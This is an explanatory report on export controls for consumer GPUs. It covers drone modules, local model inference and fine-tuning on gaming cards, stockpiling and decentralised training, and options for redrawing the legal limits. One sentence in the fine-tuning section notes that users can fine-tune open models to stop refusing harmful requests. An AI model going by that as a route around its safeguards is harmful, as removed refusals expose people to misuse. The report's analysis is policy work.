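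Tom's Hardware's *Russia allegedly field-testing deadly next-gen AI drone powered by Nvidia Jetson Orin* quotes Nvidia calling the Jetson modules "consumer-grade products" for students, developers and startups. Their price fits that description. iHLS's *Ukrainian Intelligence Uncovers Use of Western Tech in Russian Attack UAV* puts the V2U's module at $249, the price of Nvidia's basic Orin developer kit. But a Jetson is a component for building other machines, closer to an industrial part than to a console or phone. The four documented finds were all Jetson modules, not gaming cards or chips salvaged from household devices. Some may have been second-hand.

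They therefore show that a small commercial computer can get past a nearly complete ban, but not that Russia depends on consumer electronics for its weapons. The modules are also too slow to fall under the general controls on AI chips. Nvidia advertises the Orin NX at 100 trillion 8-bit operations a second, a figure that includes the speedup from skipping zeros. Without that speedup, its TPP is about 400, a twelfth of the limit for consumer chips.

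### Why drones are easier to supply than AI developers

A drone or missile needs one of these modules, and a smuggler can carry dozens in a suitcase. But about 40 Orin NX modules are needed to match the TPP of one H100, so the modules for 10,000 drones would equal about 250 H100s. Developers train leading models on tens of thousands of data-centre chips. A ban that fails to keep AI out of drones could still prevent a country from collecting enough chips to train such a model.

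But a drone usually destroys its module when it attacks, so Russia must keep buying replacements. Chips in a data centre work for years, so a small, steady flow can build up into a large stock. A developer also has more money to spend on each chip than a drone maker does. Russia's experience with machine tools suggests that high prices may not deter a determined buyer. Its imports of these tools and their components rose after the controls began, even though it paid Chinese suppliers about four times what their other customers paid.

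A similar ban would also work differently against China. Russia imported most of its electronics, and about half of all its imports in 2021 came from countries that later imposed sanctions, according to OSW's *A game of cat and mouse*. China assembles most of the world's phones and laptops, so an export ban on finished devices could not stop a factory in Shenzhen from selling a phone to a shop in the same city. A ban on the foreign chips the factory uses would also affect phones bound for American shops.

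## What AI work can one consumer device do?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single high-end gaming card can run a language model about as capable as the world's best were 6 to 12 months earlier. The owner needs only the card and a model file, which many developers publish for free. Phones and ordinary PCs can run smaller models. Memory largely determines which models a device can run and how fast, but the export limits in 3A090 are based on calculation speed.

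### Which models fit

A language model consists mostly of parameters, the numbers that training has set. To run at full speed, all of them must fit in the memory attached to the chip:

size in gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers commonly publish models with 16 bits per parameter. At that precision, a model with 32 billion parameters takes 64 gigabytes, twice the memory of an RTX 5090. Users therefore round each parameter to about 4 bits, which usually reduces accuracy slightly. The model then takes 16 gigabytes and fits on a 24 or 32 gigabyte card. A 70-billion-parameter model rounded the same way takes 35 gigabytes, too much for either card.

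The chip also needs room for a cache of intermediate results, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the whole conversation for each new word. Epoch AI allowed about 7 gigabytes for the cache of an 8,000-token conversation and 2 gigabytes for other software. (A token is a short piece of text, averaging about three quarters of an English word.) It also assumed slightly more than 4 bits per parameter, which is typical of model files. Under these assumptions, the largest model that fits has about 27 billion parameters on a 24-gigabyte card and 40 billion on a 32-gigabyte card. A 32-billion-parameter model therefore fits on the smaller card only if the user shortens the conversation or compresses the cache.

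Some models write long chains of reasoning before they answer. Epoch AI put their average output at up to 20,000 tokens. An output that long would expand the cache to about 16 gigabytes. By the same arithmetic, the ceilings on model size would fall to about 11 billion and 25 billion parameters, although there are ways to shrink the cache.

A model too big for a graphics card's memory can be stored partly in the PC's main memory. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) ran a 32-billion-parameter model of about 21 gigabytes this way on a 12-gigabyte gaming card. Long reasoning became disproportionately slow, but the model's answers did not change.

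### How fast a device can write

A model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chip has to read nearly all the parameters from memory, and this usually takes longer than the calculations. Memory bandwidth therefore sets a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the model

The RTX 5090 reads 1,792 gigabytes a second, so with a 16 gigabyte model it can write at most 112 tokens a second. The RTX 5090 D V2, Nvidia's version for China, reads 1,344 gigabytes a second and can write at most 84.

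The table repeats the calculation for other devices running 4-bit models. Memory and bandwidth figures for the cards come from Tom's Hardware. *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues, 2025) provides those for the Mac and the H200. The phone's figures are round numbers typical of recent high-end phones.

| Device | Memory | Bandwidth, GB per second | 8 billion parameters | 32 billion | 70 billion |
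|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-end phone | 12 GB | 80 | 20 tokens a second | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| RTX 5080 | 16 GB | 960 | 240 | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | 24 GB | 1,344 | 336 | 84 | Does not fit |
| RTX 5090 | 32 GB | 1,792 | 448 | 112 | Does not fit |
| Mac Studio with M4 Max chip | 128 GB | 546 | 137 | 34 | 16 |
| H200 data-centre GPU | 141 GB | 4,800 | 1,200 | 300 | 137 |

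With its large shared memory, the Mac can run models that no gaming card can hold, but more slowly.

Real speeds are usually below this limit. Intelligibberish (2026), an anonymous blog with rough figures, puts a 27-billion-parameter model on an RTX 4090 at 30 to 40 tokens a second, about half the limit. But software can raise speeds above the limit. In speculative decoding, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them together, so one reading of the parameters can yield several tokens. Epoch AI found that this could double the speed of large models.

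Other models use only some of their parameters for each token. The card must store all 35 billion parameters of Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, but it reads only about 3 billion of them for each token. Intelligibberish reports that the model runs at 100 to 120 tokens a second.

A PC can run a large language model without a graphics card if its owner can wait. *Capacity over TFLOPS* (2026) tested a 27-billion-parameter model on two ordinary processors. A desktop chip from 2022 generated 2.36 tokens a second and a laptop chip from 2018 generated 0.62, so a 1,000-word answer would take about 9 minutes on the first and 35 on the second. The paper recommends such machines for overnight work. A 2-billion-parameter model reached 19.4 tokens a second on the desktop chip, which is fast enough for conversation.

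By these calculations, the RTX 5090 D V2 generates text a quarter more slowly than the RTX 5090, and the largest model it can run shrinks from about 40 billion to 27 billion parameters. It can still run many of the models that hobbyists use. Wccftech's *NVIDIA RTX 5090 D V2 Launched Officially At 16,499 Yuan* attributes the cut-down design to a US limit on memory bandwidth of 1.4, evidently in terabytes a second, which would explain why Nvidia set the card's bandwidth just below that figure.

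### Which models people run, and how useful they are

By May 2026, a graphics card with 24 gigabytes of memory could run several new open models, which anyone can download. Intelligibberish lists Alibaba's Qwen 3.6, Google's Gemma 4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano, in versions with 26 to 35 billion parameters. It leaves out DeepSeek V4 Flash, which needs at least 33 gigabytes.

A laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory can run DeepSeek V4 Flash if the user compresses the model heavily, to about 2 bits for many of its parameters. Hugging Face's *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) compared the best open models that a MacBook with that much memory could run between May 2024 and May 2026. The top score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, rose from 10 to 47, while the MacBook's maximum memory stayed the same. Compressing a model this heavily can lower the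 quality of its answers, so DeepSeek V4 Flash may score below 47 on the laptop.

In 2026, Google released Gemma 4 E4B, a small model for phones. Tunguz, an investor, claims it matches GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's leading model 23 months earlier. His chart compares the two on a single test of short programming problems, which is weak evidence that they are equally good at other tasks.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues tested small models on about a million questions, half of them real ChatGPT prompts and most of the rest reasoning problems. The best model they could run on a local device succeeded on 71.3% of the questions in 2025, up from 23.2% in 2023. The 2025 model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, needs a machine like the Mac in the table. Qwen3-14B, which fits on a gaming card, succeeded on 60%, and Qwen3-4B, which is small enough for a phone, succeeded on about 50%.

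The researchers also report that local models could handle 88.7% of the questions, but this assumes that the user picks the best of more than 20 models for each question. The test for chat was also fairly lenient, because a local model passed if another AI judged its answer at least as good as that of Qwen3-235B, a large open model that was not the best available. The main results cover single questions and answers, not long tasks in which an AI system takes many steps by itself.

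### How far consumer hardware trails the leading models

Epoch AI based its estimate of a 6- to 12-month lag on models released up to August 2025. It fitted one trend line to the scores of the highest-scoring open models small enough for the best gaming card of the time, and another to the scores of the best models of any size. The size limit was 28 billion parameters for the RTX 4090 and 40 billion for the RTX 5090. The average time between the lines was 7.4 months on GPQA-Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, and 7.3 months on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge. It was 6.3 months on the Artificial Analysis index and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers.

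For example, a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 scored 53 on the index in July 2025, one point more than OpenAI's o1 in December 2024. But GPT-5, released about a week later, scored 69.

Three of the four measures overlap, because the index includes two of the others. Epoch AI also cautions that developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks, so the lag in everyday use may be somewhat longer. The much larger gap on LM Arena, which relies on users' preferences, is consistent with that warning.

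Epoch AI's later updates cover open models of any size, many of them far too large for a gaming card. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) put open models four months behind the best closed models, which only their developers can run or license. In October 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months, with GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, as the best open model.

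A consumer card should be further behind than that. *The Desktop Frontier* (Osman, 2026) forecast that an RTX 5090 would match GLM 5.2, an earlier model in the series, in roughly 18 months. If GLM 5.2 was about four months behind the closed models, the total lag would be nearly two years. This is one practitioner's forecast, but it suggests that the 2025 estimate may no longer hold.

### Fine-tuning on one device

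Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of a particular task or style. Adjusting every parameter takes much more memory than running the model, because the chip must also store a correction for each parameter and a record of past corrections. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 128 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters.

Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this cost. The user leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small addition to each of the chosen layers. Where a layer used to multiply its input *x* by a matrix *W*, it now calculates:

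*y* = *Wx* + *B*(*Ax*)

*A* and *B* are long, thin matrices. If *W* has 4,096 rows and columns, and *A* and *B* are each 16 numbers wide, they have 131,072 numbers together, less than 1% of the 16.8 million in *W*. The original parameters can stay at 4 bits each, so a model with 8 billion parameters needs 4 gigabytes for them, about 1 gigabyte for the added matrices and their corrections, and usually a few more for intermediate results. A 16-gigabyte gaming card is enough if the training examples are fairly short.

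On a narrow task, a small fine-tuned model can compete with far larger ones. *Sub-Billion, Super-Frontier* (2026) reports that small models fine-tuned to identify relationships described in a text, such as who is related to whom, rivalled leading models that had received no examples of the task. The paper estimates that a fine-tuned model with 3 billion parameters takes about 45 milliseconds per text on an RTX 4090, and that one with 360 million takes about 120 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

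Users can also fine-tune a model to stop refusing harmful requests. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, considered how countries might break an AI agreement that inspectors enforced through the chips. Countries would need many chips outside the inspectors' control to break its rules on developing new models, but only a few to break its rules on fine-tuning or using existing models.

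### Why chip controls cannot reach this use

A person can run or fine-tune an open model at home with one lawfully bought graphics card and a file from a public website. The RTX 5080 needs no licence under 3A090 for ordinary sales to China, and on Epoch AI's assumptions it can hold a model of about 12 billion parameters. Alibaba and other Chinese companies publish many of the best small models, so the US government couldn't stop the downloads by restricting American developers. A ban on all new graphics cards would not affect the cards people already own, and BIS would have no transaction to review when an owner downloaded a better model.

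Chinese customs began blocking imports of the RTX 5090 D V2 on 15 May 2026, according to Asia Times. Hobbyists had used the card to run open models at home, and a Chinese columnist quoted in the article wrote that many AI developers also used it for training. Buyers in China could still get the RTX 5080.

Governments worried about what one person can do with a capable model therefore need other measures, such as stronger defences against likely misuses.

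### What still needs a data centre

The largest models still do not fit on a single card. DeepSeek R1, an open model from January 2025, has 671 billion parameters. At 4 bits each, the parameters alone take up about 336 gigabytes, more than the combined memory of ten RTX 5090s.

Data centres are also much more efficient when many people or programs use the same model. A server can read the parameters once and use them to write the next token for dozens of users, a technique called batching. Saad-Falcon and colleagues found that data-centre chips did 11 to 20 times as much useful work per unit of energy when they handled 64 requests together instead of one. Even with one request at a time, Nvidia's B200 did 1.6 to 2.3 times as much work per unit of energy as the Mac.

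A gaming card can batch requests too, but it soon runs out of memory. Under Epoch AI's assumptions, an RTX 5090 running a 32-billion-parameter model has room for the cache of only one 8,000-token conversation. Models with smaller caches leave room for more conversations, but AI agents, which work through long tasks by themselves, often need to keep far more than 8,000 tokens in the cache. If each agent needed its own card, a company running 10,000 agents at once would need 10,000 RTX 5090s and up to 5.75 megawatts of power, so it would still need a data centre.

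## Could many consumer chips together train a leading AI model?

A well-funded buyer could probably train a model on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, by filling data centres with gaming cards. Matching the leading models of 2025 would take about half a million RTX 5090s running for more than three months. Volunteers have trained a model over the internet, mostly on gaming and workstation cards, but with about one ten-thousandth of the compute used for a leading model.

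### Why training chips exchange so much data

In each training step, the model processes a batch of text and the software calculates a gradient, a list of small corrections with one entry for every parameter. When several GPUs share the batch, each calculates a gradient from its own part. They must average these gradients before the next step, or their copies of the model would no longer match.

The gradient is about as large as the model. For a model with 8.6 billion parameters at 16 bits each, it takes up 17.2 gigabytes, and the usual averaging method sends roughly twice that amount over each participant's link:

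time per exchange = 2 × size of gradient ÷ link speed

The exchange takes about a tenth of a second inside an AI server, where links carry hundreds of gigabytes a second, but 23 minutes over a home connection of 200 megabits a second. *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026), a report on training over the internet, also puts the delay at tens of minutes, while a whole training step in a data centre takes less than a second.

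A large model doesn't fit in one GPU's memory, so developers also split the model. Different GPUs hold different layers, or different parts of the same layer, and pass intermediate results back and forth many times in each training step. Developers put the heaviest traffic on the links inside each server, because the network between servers is nearly ten times slower. Meta combined four ways of splitting the work to train the largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 16,384 H100s.

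Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* estimates that, even in data centres, moving data between chips will hold back training runs above about 2 × 10²⁸ arithmetic operations (FLOP). Slower links would lower that limit.

### What gaming cards lack

Nvidia's top gaming cards have had no direct link to other GPUs since the RTX 4090. An RTX 5090 has to exchange data through the PC's expansion slot, at up to about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, compared with 450 for an H100.

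The RTX 5090 also has less memory than the H100, 32 gigabytes compared with 80. Training usually takes 16 bytes of memory per parameter, so one copy of the largest Llama 3 model would need at least 203 RTX 5090s or 81 H100s. Splitting a copy across more cards means they have to send more data over those slower links.

IAPS also noted that gaming cards are the wrong shape for servers, that their driver software suits large AI jobs poorly, and that Nvidia's licence forbids using that software in data centres, which limits the buyer's access to support and repairs. IAPS judged these problems manageable for a buyer willing to do a lot of engineering, and the Chinese workshops that convert gaming cards for servers have already solved some of them. The remaining handicap would be speed, because gaming cards calculate and read their memory more slowly than data-centre chips.

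### The stockpiling study

For its 2024 study, IAPS interviewed experts in distributed computing and simulated how many high-end gaming GPUs Chinese buyers could collect by 2035 under three sets of conditions.

| Scenario | How the buyer gets the cards | IAPS's view |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Legal imports, without provoking tighter controls | Likely if controls on Chinese chipmaking mostly succeed and policy on gaming GPUs stays the same |
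| Massive investment | Very large legal imports, with broad access to the market | Implausible, because BIS would probably react, but useful as an upper limit |
| Improved enforcement | Fewer legal imports, topped up by smuggling | Better policy and enforcement could cut the stock to about a third |

The study concluded that a well-resourced effort could assemble hundreds of thousands or even millions of cards over ten years. It projected that data-centre GPUs would train large models about three times as fast as gaming GPUs in 2025 and about five times as fast in 2035. Data-centre chips were improving faster, and companies like Nvidia had a commercial reason to keep gaming cards from competing with their more expensive products.

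Even so, IAPS thought the stockpile would be enough to replicate GPT-4 quickly. Within five years, it could support a training run as large as the one IAPS expected for the then-unreleased GPT-5, but it would not let China keep up with the leading developers. IAPS also forecast that the stockpile would provide at most about a fifth as much compute as AI chips made in China, so Chinese companies would have little lasting reason to build one if their own chips and software did well.

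IAPS found that consumer GPUs offered three to six times the theoretical performance per dollar, but that advantage has since shrunk. At its launch price, an RTX 5090 gave about 3.7 times as much 16-bit training speed per dollar as the H100s in the Lui smuggling case. At recent resale prices, it gives between 0.7 and 1.2 times as much.

The speed gap may already be wider than IAPS forecast for 2035. At maximum speed, an H100 is 4.7 times as fast as an RTX 5090 at 16-bit training, and Nvidia's newer B200 is about 11 times as fast. The IAPS forecast is about actual training speed, so these ratios do not refute it. But slow links between consumer chips are more likely to widen the gap in practice than to narrow it.

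Chinese developers have also found other sources of chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies, the main pieces of silicon in its Ascend AI chips, from TSMC in violation of export controls. Huawei relied on this stock through 2024 and 2025. IAPS had expected Chinese AI chips to be roughly as fast as high-end gaming cards. If so, one enforcement failure at a chip factory gave Huawei about as much potential compute as a decade of very ambitious stockpiling.

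Smuggled data-centre GPUs are another alternative. Matching Epoch AI's central estimate of these in 16-bit training speed would take about 3.1 million RTX 5090s.

China still has less compute than the United States, so it may have some use for gaming cards. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 estimate that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. But Chinese customs now blocks one such card, the RTX 5090 D V2, whereas IAPS assumed in all three of its scenarios that American policy would set the limits on imports.

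### How many cards a large run would take

The number of cards depends on the size of the training run, its length and how much of each card's theoretical speed the operator can use:

cards = total FLOP ÷ (seconds × operations per second per card × share of speed used)

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP that lasts 100 days would need about 184,000 RTX 5090s. This assumes each card achieves 30% of its peak speed, which is about 210 trillion 16-bit operations a second in the mode that developers use for training. At 575 watts each, the cards alone would draw about 106 megawatts. With H100s at the same 30%, the run would need about 39,000 GPUs and 27 megawatts.

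The 30% figure is an assumption, and slow links could make it too high. At 15%, the operator would need twice as many cards. A longer run would need fewer cards, but Epoch AI argues that runs of more than about nine months make little economic sense, partly because hardware and methods keep improving. A nine-month run would still take about 68,000 cards.

GPT-4 provides a check on the IAPS forecast. Outside estimates put its training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a fifth of the example, which would require about 37,000 RTX 5090s running for 100 days. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a report from CSIS, another Washington think tank, puts the number of GPUs OpenAI used at about 25,000. If these were A100s, as press reports suggested, about 37,000 RTX 5090s would also match their combined speed. A few hundred thousand cards would therefore be more than enough to train a model of that size.

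The leading runs have grown since then. Epoch AI found that the largest models trained over the internet had used about 1,000 times less compute than leading models. The largest on its list was Consilience, a 40-billion-parameter model from the start-up Nous Research. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token of text, so training Consilience on 1.2 trillion tokens took about 2.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Leading runs would therefore have used about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

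| Size of run | FLOP | RTX 5090s for 100 days | Power for the cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 2 × 10²⁵ | 37,000 | 21 MW |
| Worked example | 10²⁶ | 184,000 | 106 MW |
| Leading models of 2025 | 3 × 10²⁶ | 551,000 | 317 MW |

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grew four- to fivefold each year from 2010 to 2024. If that growth continued, matching the leaders a year later would take 2.2 to 2.8 million RTX 5090s. A buyer who took ten years to collect a million cards would fall further behind during that time.

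Breakdowns would also be a serious problem at this scale. Avraham and colleagues cite Meta's record of 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days of training Llama 3, or about one every three hours. If gaming cards failed as often as Meta's H100s, a run on 184,000 of them would stop about every 17 minutes. In standard training, one failed GPU holds up all the others, and the operator has to restart from the last saved copy of the model. A stockpiler would need software that could keep training after a card fails.

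### What a stockpile would reveal

Buying 184,000 RTX 5090s would be hard to hide. That is about 0.4% of a year's worldwide shipments of separate graphics cards, but a larger share of RTX 5090 shipments, because the 5090 is the most expensive model and accounts for a small part of the market. At recent resale prices, the cards would cost $1.1 billion to $2 billion. Even an order for 1% of them would stand out in a distributor's records, so the buyer would have to spread purchases over many sellers and several years.

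The operator would also need about 23,000 servers, with eight cards in each. If processors, networking and cooling added 40% to the cards' power draw, the site would use almost 150 megawatts. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* gives 240 megawatts for OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, and 350 for xAI's original Colossus in Memphis. A site using more than half as much power as Abilene would need a large power connection and a lot of cooling equipment, and researchers already estimate the capacity of individual Chinese data centres such as Horinger.

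The operator could divide the cards among ten sites of about 15 megawatts each, and each site would look like an ordinary data centre. Epoch AI has described how a much larger, 10-gigawatt training run could work across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart. But the sites would need fast connections to one another, and dividing the cards among them would not hide the purchases.

The purchases are also the most useful evidence for American officials, who can still block a sale while the cards are outside China. By the time officials find a building full of cards in Inner Mongolia, BIS can refuse further exports but cannot take those cards back.

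### Could the cards stay in people's homes?

Cards in private homes would need no new building or power connection. Owners outside China could also contribute to a Chinese training run over the internet, so customs officers would have no shipment to stop.

Volunteers have pooled more than enough GPUs before. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), a paper on AI governance, notes that Folding@home, a project that simulates how proteins fold, had 280,000 GPUs at its peak. But each volunteer's computer could work on a separate piece of a simulation. In March 2025 the researcher Ege Erdil called it almost impossible to train a leading model on a network of ordinary computers, because the internet was too slow and unreliable. He considered several small data centres more realistic, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*.

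Since then, developers have greatly reduced the amount of data that participants need to exchange. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, describe what they call the largest training run over the internet so far, for a model with 72 billion parameters. Each participant trained its own copy for 30 steps, which took 20 minutes, without contacting the others. It then calculated how much each parameter had changed and sent only the 64 largest changes in each block of 4,096, using 2 bits for each value and 12 for its position. It added what it had left out to the next round's changes, so small corrections that kept recurring were eventually sent. The participants then averaged the changes and began the next round from the same model.

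Sending 64 values of 14 bits instead of 4,096 values of 32 bits cuts the data in each exchange by a factor of 146. Exchanging data once every 30 steps instead of at every step brings the total reduction to a factor of about 4,400. Each exchange took 70 seconds, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time on training. In INTELLECT-1, an earlier run by the start-up Prime Intellect, they spent 82.1% of the time on training, even though participants exchanged data only once every 100 steps.

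Covenant-72B was trained on data-centre GPUs, not home computers. Each participant needed at least eight B200s, and on average about 17 participants contributed to each round. Each participant also had to hold the whole model, which takes 1.15 terabytes at 16 bytes per parameter, or the memory of 36 RTX 5090s.

The connections were probably also faster than most homes have. Each set of compressed changes is about 2 gigabytes, so downloading 17 sets in 70 seconds takes nearly 4 gigabits a second. Lidin and colleagues give limits that sound like home broadband, 500 megabits a second for downloads and 110 for uploads, but these make sense if they apply to each of a participant's eight GPUs separately.

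### A training run on gaming cards

Pluralis Research, another start-up, came much closer to using home hardware. In 2025 it ran a public test with a model of about 7.5 billion parameters. From May to June 2026 it trained Pluralis-8B, which has 8.6 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens. Avraham and colleagues, who built the system, let 330 outside machines join over 40 days, with about 60 connected at any time. Of these, 55% had an RTX 4090 or 5090, 23% had workstation cards and 22% had the L40S, a data-centre GPU.

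Pluralis divided the model into seven groups of layers, so each machine had to hold only one group. The machines passed intermediate results along the chain, compressed about 100-fold. Machines with the same layers kept their copies similar by averaging a random 5% of the parameters every 20 steps while training continued. If a machine dropped out, the system sent its work to another with the same layers. Machines joined 669 times and left 607 times during the run.

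For each unit of theoretical computing speed, the network processed 63% as many tokens as a cluster of H100s. The model learned almost as well as one trained in a data centre. In smaller tests, Avraham and colleagues found that training still worked when some machines were ten times as fast as others, and got worse only when fewer than about 85% of machines took part in the averaging.

An earlier experiment also suggests that compression can overcome slow links. *Subspace Networks* (2025) describes training an 8-billion-parameter model on 64 L4 data-centre GPUs in North America, Europe and Asia. With compression, the run was as fast as one in a single region, whereas without it the run was 13 times slower.

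But Pluralis-8B depended on more than volunteers with gaming PCs. Pluralis supplied about 44 machines and kept the first and last groups of layers entirely on its own hardware. It also controlled who could join. Outside machines needed at least 24 gigabytes of graphics memory, 80 gigabytes of main memory and a 200-megabit connection. The median outside machine had 504 gigabytes of main memory, several times what a gaming PC normally has, so many contributors were probably using servers or professional workstations.

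| Run | Year | Parameters | Approximate FLOP | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 2024 | 10 billion | 6 × 10²² | Up to 112 H100 data-centre GPUs |
| Covenant-72B | 2026 | 72 billion | 4.8 × 10²³ | On average, at least 135 B200 data-centre GPUs |
| Pluralis-8B | 2026 | 8.6 billion | 3.1 × 10²² | Mostly gaming and workstation cards, plus Pluralis's own machines |

The run that made the most use of consumer cards was therefore the smallest of the three. Covenant-72B used about 15 times as much compute, but still about 600 times less than a leading model of 2025. Its results are closer to those of 2023: it scored 67.1% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, while Meta's Llama 2 70B, released that year, scored 65.6%. Size alone did not ensure a good result. An early version of Consilience, with 40 billion parameters, scored 24.2%, about the same as guessing among the four answers.

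Doing 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take a network about 1,300 times as powerful as the one that trained Pluralis-8B, or about 135,000 similar machines. Computers at only 612 internet addresses asked to join the Pluralis-8B run. A larger model would also need more groups of layers, lengthening the chain and adding to the delays. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) found promising early results for models of a few billion parameters, but no clear measurements of how costs change as the model grows and the machines are spread more widely. Erdil's conclusion about leading models has held so far, although slow connections are now less of an obstacle than when he reached it.

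Smaller groups can still train useful models this way. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) describes an earlier project in which volunteers with consumer hardware finished training in 22 days. The same work would have taken more than three months on a server with eight V100s, Nvidia's 2017 data-centre GPU.

### Why phones and consoles add little

Consoles have enough raw speed in total. A PlayStation 5 can do about 20 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so at 30% use, about 1.9 million of them, or 2% of those Sony has shipped, could match the worked example. But a PlayStation 5 has only 16 gigabytes of memory, shared between its main processor and graphics chip, so it would have failed both of Pluralis's memory requirements. Sony also controls what software its consoles can run, as the US Air Force found with its PlayStation 3 cluster.

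Phones are slower and harder to combine. If a phone's GPU could sustain 2 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the same run would take about 19 million phones, plugged in and running continuously for 100 days. Most phones would overheat or slow down long before the 100 days were over.

Memory would be an even greater problem. If each phone could spare 6 gigabytes, one copy of a model the size of Covenant-72B would have to be split across 192 phones. With a 30-millisecond delay between phones, a batch of text would take nearly 6 seconds just to travel through the chain, and the corrections would take as long to come back. Every time an owner unplugged a phone or left the house, the system would have to find another phone with the same part of the model.

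## Could the legal line be moved, and what would that cost?

BIS could change the limit for consumer chips by publishing a new rule, as it did in October 2023. A much lower limit would cover popular gaming cards, and a higher one would let Chinese companies order the RTX 5090 freely. BIS could also classify chips by a technical test instead of by how their makers market them, but some data-centre GPUs are nearly the same as gaming cards. The think tank IAPS recommended keeping the consumer exemption for now and refusing particular sales instead.

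### Keep the exemption but refuse risky sales

The exemption depends partly on whether a chip is "designed or marketed" for data centres, so the maker can influence whether its chip is exempt. IAPS still advised BIS to keep this wording for now, arguing that it is very hard to write a precise technical definition that chip designers cannot exploit. It knew of no proposal that was good enough, but wanted BIS to keep looking for one. It also wanted makers to help by building gaming cards that differ more clearly from data-centre GPUs. The drawback of waiting is that an ordinary Chinese company can keep buying cards such as the RTX 5080, in any quantity, without BIS hearing of it.

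Exporters of faster cards must notify BIS to use licence exception NAC, and IAPS wanted BIS to object more often. IAPS proposed refusing the exception to companies on the Entity List and to firms tied to them by ownership or partnership. US rules already generally deny licence exceptions to listed companies, so the change would mainly affect their associates. A listed company could still buy through a firm with no visible connection to it, or buy second-hand, since the first owner in China can resell a card there without notifying BIS.

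IAPS also proposed refusing the exception for any future gaming card that suits large AI jobs well, whoever the buyer is. BIS moved in this direction in January 2025. Under its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), officials who received a notice would check whether the chip's TPP exceeded 2,800, whether its memory bandwidth exceeded 1,000 gigabytes a second, and whether the buyer would combine it with others in a data centre. The RTX 5090 exceeds both figures. The RTX 5080 exceeds only the first, and exporters do not have to file a notice for it.

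Makers would object that they plan a card years before its launch and could not know whether officials would judge it too good at AI. With a fixed limit, they would know in advance. A refusal would also block sales only to China, other embargoed countries and companies based in them, so smugglers could still buy the same card elsewhere.

### Could a technical test separate games from AI?

A maker cannot pass a hardware test by changing its advertising. Besides calculation speed, the obvious measures are memory size, memory bandwidth and interconnect. The table compares some current and recent products, using their makers' figures.

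| Product | Sold for | Memory, GB | Bandwidth, GB per second | Direct link to other GPUs, GB per second each way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mac Studio with M4 Max | Personal use | 128 | 546 | None |
| RTX 5080 | Games | 16 | 960 | None |
| RTX 4090 | Games | 24 | 1,008 | None |
| RTX 5090 D V2 | Games | 24 | 1,344 | None |
| RTX 5090 | Games | 32 | 1,792 | None |
| L40S | Data centres | 48 | 864 | None |
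| H20 | Data centres | 96 | 4,000 | 450 |
| H100 | Data centres | 80 | 3,350 | 450 |

Memory size alone would be a poor basis for the legal line. A limit low enough to catch the RTX 5090 would also catch Macs and other PCs with large shared memories. Workshops can also change a card's memory after it is sold. Tom's Hardware France's *Nvidia humilié ?* cites reports that Chinese companies have had RTX 5090 D V2 cards rebuilt with 48 gigabytes for AI work.

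Memory bandwidth would be a better test. A limit of 1,000 gigabytes a second would leave the Mac, the RTX 5080 and games consoles uncontrolled. But the L40S, a data-centre GPU, has slower memory than the RTX 4090, so the limit would cover the gaming card but not the server chip. The RTX 5080 is also within about 4% of the limit already, and because games benefit from fast memory, its successor would probably exceed it.

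Nvidia would design cards to fit a new limit, as it apparently did with the RTX 5090 D V2. The limit would still make each card less useful for AI, though buyers could make up some of the loss by using more cards.

Interconnect speed separates data-centre GPUs from consumer devices most cleanly. A limit of 100 gigabytes a second would cover the H20 and H100 but no gaming card or PC in the table. It would remove the RTX 5090 and L40S from the controls. Nvidia could also slow the links on its data-centre GPUs to get under the limit, as it did under the 2022 rule. Buyers running models that fit on one card don't need the links.

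BIS could combine the tests, for example by controlling any fast chip that exceeds a limit on memory, bandwidth or interconnect. The memory limit would cover the L40S, and a chip that stayed below all three limits would have real handicaps for AI. But the L40S, a server card, and the RTX 4090, a gaming card, use the same silicon design. A workshop that adds memory to an RTX 4090 gets something close to an L40S, and a test of the card as Nvidia sold it cannot prevent that.

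### A lower or higher speed limit

BIS could keep the definition and change the TPP limit. The table shows which products different limits for consumer chips would cover, using TPP scores calculated from advertised speeds.

| TPP limit | Examples of consumer products covered |
|---|---|
| 7,000 | None of the cards below |
| 4,800 (present limit) | RTX 4090, RTX 5090 |
| 4,000 | Also the RTX 5090 D and D V2 |
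| 2,400 | Also the RTX 5080, the RTX 5070 Ti and possibly the PlayStation 5 Pro |
| 1,600 | Also the RTX 5070 |

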